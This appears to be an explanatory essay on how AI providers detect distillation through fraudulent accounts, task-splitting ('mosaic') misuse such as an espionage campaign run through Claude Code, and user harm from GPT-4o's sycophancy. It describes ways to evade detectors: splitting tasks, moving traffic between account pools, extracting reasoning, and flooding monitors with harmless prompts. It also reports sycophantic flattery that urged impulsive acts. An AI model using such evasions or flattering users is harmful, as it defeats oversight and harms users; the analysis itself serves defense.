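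The owner's staff are another risk, since some need to work with the weights and others can change the cap. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access, which makes it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone. But the 2025 report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its measures must withstand, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It also excludes governments that specifically target the company. The August 2026 report keeps both exclusions and, according to ai.rud.is, states that no leading AI developer can yet withstand such attackers.

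A thief can also bypass the network by carrying out a drive. Taking a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive out of a building in ten minutes moves data at about 13 Gbit/s. The verification method of Rinberg and colleagues explicitly excludes physical theft, and no network cap can measure it. Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its goals in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own data centres. It also plans to run some of the systems that serve its models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

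Isolation would still let answers out, because customers need them. Even if the answers contain no hidden weights, a competitor can collect enough of them to train a similar model (see the next case).

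## Copying a model through thousands of accounts

A competitor that can't steal a model's weights can still distil the model by training its own on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and Claude's response. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

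Anthropic could lose part of its lead over competitors. It also argues that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic says that in its own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. The filter that blocks weapons instructions doesn't prevent this harm, because the copier doesn't need to ask about weapons.

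The prompts looked harmless too. Anthropic published an approximation of one, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst who knows statistics and the subject, and to draw conclusions from real data with its reasoning fully shown. Any market research firm might send that. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, as a school might, and could use the grades to train its own model. In its oddest request, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, but a maths teacher could want the same.

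### About 670 exchanges per account

Sixteen million exchanges divided among 24,000 accounts comes to about 670 each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month that would be 22 a day. A programmer with a coding agent can easily exceed this, because each step the agent takes is a separate exchange. The runaway accounting agent made 670 calls in less than three minutes. A limit high enough for ordinary customers would not have stopped the average account.

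Moonshot's accounts were busier than the average. It used "hundreds" of them for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 each. A per-account limit might have caught some of them, but a business that runs agents all day could make as many exchanges.

Later campaigns followed a similar pattern. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and calls this the largest such campaign it has measured. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives figures from an earlier Anthropic accusation against the same company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) describes a July campaign against OpenAI. The table shows the average activity per account, using rounded figures.

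| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | not stated | 670 | – |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
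| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | 4 | 2 |

Even on Alibaba's busiest day, each account sent only one request every 100 seconds. The OpenAI case is the hardest to stop with a per-account limit, since a casual user may send more than four prompts in two days. The number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

A limit on each account would have to be very low to prevent this copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. It also cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune its reasoning model, R1. At Lambert's rates, a copier could collect that many tokens in 256,000 to 683,000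 exchanges, or 11 to 28 for each of 24,000 accounts. Both estimates are rough, but a lifetime limit of 28 exchanges per account would make the product useless to almost everyone who pays for it.

### How Anthropic connected the accounts

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for what the accounts had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and coordinated their timing, apparently to spread the load. Variations on the data-analyst prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Request metadata (the technical details that accompany a prompt) matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen some of the same actors on their services. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that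 campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

This evidence involves both kinds of safeguard. A classifier has to read the prompts to find the repeated wording, while the number of repetitions, the timing and the shared payments are counts and measurements. Neither type of evidence would have been enough alone, because the prompt is harmless when one firm sends it and heavy traffic is normal for a large customer.

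A made-up example shows why it helps to combine evidence from prompts with payment details. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 400 of which belong to a copier, and on any day one honest account in 1,000 sends something like the data-analyst prompt. Blocking every account that sent one would block about 1,000 honest customers along with the 400. Now suppose the provider finds 500 accounts that paid with the same few cards, and 400 of them sent such a prompt that day. Among 500 unrelated honest accounts, it would expect at most one to have sent it.

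That rules out coincidence, but the accounts could still belong to an insurance company whose staff all use the same internal tool. The provider has to find out who is behind them, which is harder when the copier buys access from a reseller. These resellers, known as transfer stations, run large networks of accounts and replace the ones that providers ban. Anthropic found one that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. CNAS argues that purchased credentials hide the customer's identity, rented connections hide the location, and mixing the requests makes copying hard to distinguish from normal use. The provider can still see the prompts, because the model has to process them.

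Copiers can make the prompts ordinary as well. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. These are the 300,000 relayed requests in the table. They came from people with real work to do, so no template connected them. This is the same-text argument in a very pure form, because the same customer could have sent the same words to Claude directly and nobody would have objected. (The customers had reason to object to the forwarding, since some of the requests contained passwords and confidential company data.)

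SenseTime, another company that Anthropic accuses, bought records of conversations from data vendors. The vendors had got them from apps and routing services that people used to reach Claude. Anthropic could have inspected every conversation as it happened and found only users asking questions, because the copying began only after someone sold the records.

Finding a campaign doesn't necessarily end it either. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June averaged 640,000 a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges between May and July came after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day. So either the campaign more than tripled its pace after Anthropic had identified it, or the first count missed a great deal. Anthropic reports that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to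 trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

### What another account costs

If a provider allows L requests per account, someone with n accounts can make n × L requests. The limit is therefore only as strong as the obstacles to opening another account. Computer scientists call this the Sybil problem, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. John Douceur described it in 2002 and argued that a network with no central authority to vouch for identities can't prevent one participant from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. An AI provider is a central authority, so it can do better by checking identities, though the checks burden both the provider and its customers.

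Suppose a new account costs a dollars, including any fake details it needs, and can send L requests. Opening accounts then adds a/L dollars to the price of each request. At $2 an account and 670 requests per account, that is 0.3 cents per request, or $48,000 for 16 million requests. Using the model would cost far more, at $1.5 million for the low end of Lambert's estimate if a million tokens cost $10.

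The provider can raise a/L by lowering the limit or by making accounts more expensive. If it cut the limit from 670 to 56, the copier would need about 286,000 accounts, costing $571,000 in total. If it kept the limit at 670 and made each account cost $50, the copier would need to spend $1.2 million. Raising the account price is usually better for honest customers, who pay for one account once but would run into a low limit every day.

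Banning accounts has the same effect as lowering the limit on requests per account. If the provider typically detects an account after 100 requests, the copier gets about 100 requests from it, even if the official limit is higher. Resellers already plan for bans. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses. Resellers also have many customers who only want help with programming or translation. These customers share the cost of replacing banned accounts, so a copier may pay only part of it.

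The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), issued on 8 September, advises companies to watch for accounts that reach maximum usage immediately and subscriptions with far more use than one person would need. A provider could also start every account with a low limit and raise it after a few months of normal use. A copier would then have to buy old accounts or pay for months of subscriptions before getting much out of them. But an honest start-up that launches a popular product in its first week would run into the same limit.

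A provider that can link accounts can apply one limit to the whole group, just as a company-wide spending cap covers all of a thief's service accounts. But no single provider sees every account, because a copier can reach one model through its developer and through several cloud companies. CNAS notes that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their prompts and answers with the companies that make the models. This protects customers' privacy but also keeps those companies from seeing part of a copying campaign. Companies are slow to share what they know because of US law on disclosing customer records and worries about breaking competition law.

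CNAS proposes that the companies exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from data, so that they could find matching prompts without showing each other the text. But changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash, and Anthropic describes copiers who sent many variations of a prompt. The companies would therefore need a type of hash that tolerates small changes, and that would sometimes match prompts from unrelated people.

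### Asking for identification

The most direct way to make accounts scarce is to tie each one to a person or a registered company. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't pass. It has also tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, the types people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

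A copier can pay real people to pass the check. If each person charged $50 per account, the 24,000 accounts would cost the $1.2 million calculated above. That might deter a small company but probably not one the size of Alibaba. The check also doesn't prevent the use of stolen accounts and API keys, whose owners may have passed it honestly.

Identity checks also burden honest users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would be less frank if the provider also had a copy of their passport. Someone could steal the copies, or a government could demand them. Some people have no suitable documents, and others have good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who wants advice on reporting a crime at work.

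Checking only suspicious accounts greatly reduces this burden. Even so, a service with 100 million honest users that wrongly suspected 0.1% of them would ask 100,000 innocent people for identification. A check that enforces a ban on whole countries also shuts out people there who have nothing to do with distillation, including the many ordinary developers and researchers who are customers of the resellers. Anthropic excludes them on purpose, for what it describes as national security reasons.

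### Making each answer less useful to a copier

Providers can also reduce what a copier learns from each exchange, without limiting the number of accounts. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially useful for training, so the leading companies hide it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment in which models trained on exact reasoning did better at programming and defensive security than models trained on summaries.

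Hiding the reasoning is difficult because the model may need it again later in the conversation. In the July campaign, the copiers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the copiers did not break the encryption. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using a similar method: saving the code that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then asking Claude in a new session to turn it back into text.

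OpenAI has fixed the bug that allowed this. Its system now also discards the stored reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message, and it scans the model's commands to tools for leaked reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has made similar changes, and its early results showed that copiers had 90% to 99% less data to harvest, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If each exchange yields a tenth as much data, a copier needs ten times as many exchanges, and ten times as many accounts at the same per-account limit, whether or not the provider knows which accounts belong to the copier.

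These measures have drawbacks. Anthropic warns in its developer guide that some programs may need adjustment, including those that shorten a long conversation or change the available tools partway through. It expects its classifiers to block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. The objection is serious for anyone who relies on a trajectory judge, because the judge then has less to read.

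Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't protect its answers either. When DeepSeek used Claude to grade other models' work, it wanted the grades, which no provider can withhold from a customer who asked for them. The advisory recommends subtly altering the responses to suspected copiers to make the data less useful, which seems risky. A customer wrongly suspected of copying can complain about a refusal, but may build a product on altered answers without noticing that they are worse. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies have systems for checking the quality of the data they collect, so they might notice the change before an innocent customer did.

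### Theft, common practice or heavy use

The accused companies have said little publicly. None of the three accused in February had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations, and Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when it covered the case in June. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US government's claims "groundless and legally unsound". The Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has since accused SenseTime as well.

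The point that distillation is common practice is partly right. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission. Fortune (2026) describes the line between illicit distillation and standard practice as blurred. Anthropic's objection is also awkward because the company paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. It has a commercial interest in the accusations too, because it cites them as a reason to keep restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, where several of its competitors are based.

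Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the labs with "high confidence" from network addresses and request metadata, but it hasn't published the underlying records. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking the core of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot, and declined to share more for security reasons. There is some corroboration, though it comes from another competitor. Just Security cites OpenAI's statement to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and get around its restrictions.

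The government advisory, which should have been the independent source, names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI, but some of its details are careless. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used Sonnet 4.5 to train a later version of V3, but the advisory's dates would still be wrong.

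It is also unclear how much the copying helped. The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judges that it clearly contributed to Moonshot's newest model but was far from the whole explanation, since the model is also very large. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained the model on OpenAI's outputs. CNAS explains that measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

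The false accounts make the disclosed cases easier to judge. A software company might instead open one account in its own name, have Claude grade 50,000 customer-service replies against the same criteria, and use the grades to train a small model of its own. Its requests would be numerous, repetitive and concentrated on one skill, which are signs that Anthropic looks for. Some providers welcome such work, and OpenAI sells tools for it. Whether a provider objects depends on what the new model is for and whether it will compete with the provider's own. A provider can ask the customer about that, but can't work it out from the requests or their number.

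## Harmful projects split into harmless requests

Someone who wants forbidden help can ask for it in parts, so that each request looks ordinary. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used this method with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into other organisations' computer systems. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, though it sometimes invented results, which the operators then had to check.

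The operators presented the intrusion to Claude as small, routine technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. This worked until the sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Anthropic doesn't say exactly which signal exposed the group, but its investigators found two useful measurements. At its busiest, the campaign made several requests a second, too many for a person to type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was reading stolen files. Neither measurement would be proof alone, since an honest programmer's agent can also work fast and read a lot.

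Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began to develop early-warning systems for autonomous attacks. The method still spread, and by September 2026 Anthropic had found it among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how they coordinate the model's work than for their technical skill.

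### Mosaic prompting

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had described the general idea two years earlier in *LLM Censorship* (2023), under the name "mosaic prompting". Suppose a user wants a forbidden text w, made of pieces e₁, …, eₙ and a structure S that shows how they fit together, so that w = S(e₁, …, eₙ). If every piece is permissible, the user can request each one in a separate conversation and then put them together without the model. A filter that reads one conversation receives one piece, without the others or S. Isaac Asimov used a similar loophole in his fiction, where robots that may not harm people poison someone because each robot's action seems innocent.

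*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a fraud case from OpenAI in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

In practice, mosaic prompting works only if the user knows S. A chatbot that will print any letter of the alphabet could in principle supply every forbidden text, but only to someone who already knows which letters to ask for. The method is most useful to people who understand how the parts fit together but lack the skill or time to make them.

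### How much splitting helps an attacker

An attacker can also divide the work between two models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this by pairing a strong model that refuses malicious requests with a weak one that accepts them but often can't carry them out. The strong model did the difficult, harmless part of each task and the weak model did the rest. In the main test, the goal of each of the 300 tasks was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged the results.

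| Weak model | Success alone (better of two methods) | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0%. The paper's headline result, the jump from 3% to 43%, is the largest gain in the table, and Mixtral gained only six points. On 130 tasks requiring hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 21.5% of the time and the best single model 10.8%. For explicit images in unrealistic settings, the figures were 30% and 2%. All these models are now obsolete, and human experts might have marked the programs differently. The experiment still showed that a model can contribute to misuse without writing anything malicious.

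Later researchers needed harder questions, because a test can't show whether splitting the task helped if a weak model can answer the question alone or a strong one answers it without refusing. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that Claude refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and on which several strong models without refusal safeguards gave the same answer. About 1% met all three conditions, including 50 multiple-choice questions on biology.

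GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. However, a refusal scores zero, while guessing among four options would score 25%, so the attacker gains less than the rise from 1.3% suggests. Splitting also helped less against models that refused less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.7% right when asked directly, 82.0% with splitting and 88.7% with the best jailbreaks.

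In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine models, some as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on two harmful projects. They gave each model the same subtasks in three ways and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the project needed. The success rate was 18.7% when a single prompt contained all the subtasks, 26% when they arrived one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. For some models, including GPT-5.4, splitting up the subtasks made no meaningful difference.

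### Remembering what a user asked before

If a provider keeps a record of each user's requests, a safeguard can look for a harmful project across them. Brown and colleagues used the AUC to measure how much this helps. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a standard open filter, scored 0.60 on single prompts from split questions, and 0.76 after the team trained it on examples of the attack. After the same training, it scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks.

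The simplest way to give a classifier memory is to show it the user's last hundred or so prompts. An attacker can defeat this by adding harmless prompts. With 20 harmless prompts for each harmful one, the last 100 prompts include only about five harmful ones, and the classifier no longer sees the earlier parts of the project. The team therefore kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history, however old they were, and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single prompts to 0.86 for classifying users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

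Choosing the 30 prompts is difficult. Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, 20 of them harmful, and the scorer has an AUC of 0.76. Each harmless prompt then has a 24% chance of ranking above a given harmful one, so on average about 91 of the 380 harmless prompts would do so, and many harmful prompts would not make the list of 30. Everyday traffic should be easier to sort, because the harmless prompts in the test came from less dangerous questions on similar subjects. But in the team's tests, diluting the attack with harmless prompts raised false alarms considerably.

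Isak and Dressman keep an inventory instead of a list of prompts. Experts first write down the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session j, a model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks the components they supplied, which gives a row of zeros and ones, vⱼ. The user's inventory is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR v₃ OR …

so a component stays on record once the user has obtained it, and repeated or harmless sessions add nothing. The system flags the user when V contains a set fraction of the components of any listed attack.

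They compared this with a detector that judges each session separately and one that picks out the 20 most suspicious messages. The test had 336 user histories. The published percentages fit an even split into 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, which gives these counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | False alarms (of 168) |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
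| Inventory of components | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Memory clearly helps, but the inventory beat the simpler memory, a list of messages, by only five attacks. The inventory does appear more robust against flooding. When the researchers copied one attack session's messages 25 times to crowd out the others, the message list's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, while the inventory's fell from 73% to 66%. Results with fewer copies were erratic, though, and at 15 copies the message list did better.

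Six false alarms in 168 is a rate of 3.6%. With 100 attackers among a million users, the inventory would flag 75 attackers and about 36,000 honest users, so most flags would be wrong, as with the weapons filter. The real rate could be quite different, partly because some of the "harmless" histories in the test were failed attacks. The inventory also never shrinks, so an honest web developer who needs login forms and code that sends email could gradually collect components of a phishing kit.

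A provider could avoid this selection by giving a model the complete history, but the model may still miss attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this approach with Claude models on two sets of 54 scenarios. When attacks were visible only across sessions, detection rates fell by about half, both for the model that read everything and for a judge that read one session at a time. The full-history model missed attacks even though it had the information the judge lacked. The histories fit easily into its context window, so nothing was cut off. A third version, which received only the 50 highest-ranked fragments, kept its detection rate. The test was small and used first-draft prompts, so better instructions might help the full-history model.

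Checking complete histories promptly also takes many tokens, because the model has to reread the whole record after every session. For 100 sessions of 5,000 tokens each, that adds up to about 25 million tokens. Reading the record once at the end takes only 500,000, but the attack may already have succeeded by then.

### Linking requests from different accounts

Each of these memories covers only one user, so an attacker can start again with a second account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for related requests across accounts. To test it, they built an attack in which an open model directed GPT-5.2 without giving it the whole task. The open model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone, but solved 37 to 40% of them by directing GPT-5.2. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only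 a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

The new monitor gives each request a suspicion score. It then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the embedding with the centres of clusters of similar requests. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. When a cluster contains enough suspicious requests, or a new request looks suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

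Using cluster centres reduces computation. With a million earlier requests grouped into 1,000 clusters, the monitor makes 1,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. The slow step, in which the language model reads several requests, is rare enough that about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

The team hid attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations:

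| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Linked | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Linking accounts halved the false alarms in the last pair of rows. But on most services attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, so most refusals would again fall on honest users. The test also counts a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. An attacker may be able to get the refused piece from another account, so the share of campaigns that fail could be much lower than the share caught.

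Six testers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter related requests among several clusters and delay the review. Brown and colleagues responded by having the monitor check a group of nearby clusters. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt across accounts. The researchers accept that a determined attacker can still hide enough of the evidence to complete part of a task.

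### Measuring what an attacker learns

A different approach is to stop classifying answers as harmful or harmless and measure how much they reveal in total. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call someone who pieces together forbidden knowledge from permitted answers an "inferential adversary". If the attacker gave the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p₀ before the conversations and p₁ after them, the leakage is

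p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀).

If an attacker's confidence in the answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

The team tested this on biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 classed as unsafe, and used the same filter to check all the model's inputs and outputs. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreaking method. Each attack took about six exchanges, of which the filter flagged an average of 0.34 for splitting and 1.15 for the jailbreak. Splitting also leaked more in the other three comparisons, though one of those differences could easily have been due to chance.

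This measure suggests a budget for information. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers together leak at most kε, plus whatever they reveal only in combination. (That extra term is zero under some assumptions, for example if the answers are independent of each other given what the attacker wants to know.) To enforce ε, the provider can return the real answer with probability

t = min(ε / L, 1)

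and a blank one otherwise, where L is the most that any single answer could leak.

Suppose L is 0.5 and the provider will tolerate a total leakage of 1 over 100 questions. Then ε is 0.01 and t is 0.02, so 98 of the 100 answers would be blank, for honest users as well as attackers. The provider could limit the scheme to dangerous subjects, but a chemist would still find the service useless. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees such a limit must cause some loss, because the limit also restricts what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the attacker's.

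The budget is also hard to apply. In the experiment, the researchers could read the attacker's beliefs directly from a model's probabilities. A provider can't do that with a person, so it would have to guess both p₀ and L.

### When no company has all the pieces

Suppose a project needs 12 components and a provider flags any user who has obtained six. A single account would be flagged halfway through, and so would two accounts with six components each, but three accounts with four each would not. If the provider discovers that the three accounts belong together, it can count all 12, though the case of the copied model shows how hard it can be to link accounts. But if the attacker gets four components from each of three companies, no company has a record of more than four, however well it links its own accounts.

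The companies could lower the threshold to four, which would flag many more honest users, or pool their records, which would expose a lot of private conversation. Even a complete pool would have gaps. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the openly malicious work went to a weak model that anyone can download, and the companies would have no record of what an attacker does with a model on their own computer.

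The provider's spending caps and rate limits don't help much either, because twelve short conversations cost very little and look like light use. The espionage campaign was easier to notice because it was large and fast, but a more patient group could have worked slowly. The provider also can't measure the harm directly, because the attacker assembles the pieces on their own computer and the damage happens in someone else's network.

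The victim can measure the harm from a project split into many requests more easily than the AI provider can. A cap on the data leaving a company's database limits the theft whether the thief used one prompt or a thousand, and an employer can check an applicant's identity without knowing who wrote the cover letter. This is a good reason to limit effects where the damage would occur, even if the AI provider has excellent filters.

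A chemical weapon may have no measurable effects until someone uses it, so the provider's filter matters more. The filter still helps when an attacker splits the project into separate requests, because some steps are dangerous enough to block by themselves. To get around the filter, the attacker has to divide those steps into smaller questions. The smaller the questions, the more the attacker must already know about combining the answers, and novices are the least likely to know this.

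## Chatbot conversations that harm a user over weeks

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

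A filter would have found little to block, because chatbots are allowed to tell users that they are right. The users also were not hiding anything, unlike the attackers who split up a forbidden project. Any harm from such conversations builds up in the user.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

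A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer totals 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w is above one third. Now suppose w starts at 15% and two changes each add ten percentage points. Either change alone raises w to only 25% and leaves the model candid, so testing them separately would not reveal that together they raise w to 35% and make the model flattering.

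Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

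The user trial was a consequence-based check because it measured how real people responded, but it measured the wrong consequence. Someone who has just been told that quitting their job is brave will probably press thumbs-up, even if they regret quitting six months later. The ratings were also used both as a reward in training and as a measure in user trials, so a model that had learned to get high ratings would naturally do well in the trials. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

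### Long conversations and the lawsuits

OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports the admission alongside a lawsuit by Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple who say that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

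OpenAI later said that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries cover only these acute dangers, which usually show up in some message, and not a person's slowly growing dependence on the chatbot.

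On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three suits that week in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court has yet tested the October allegations.

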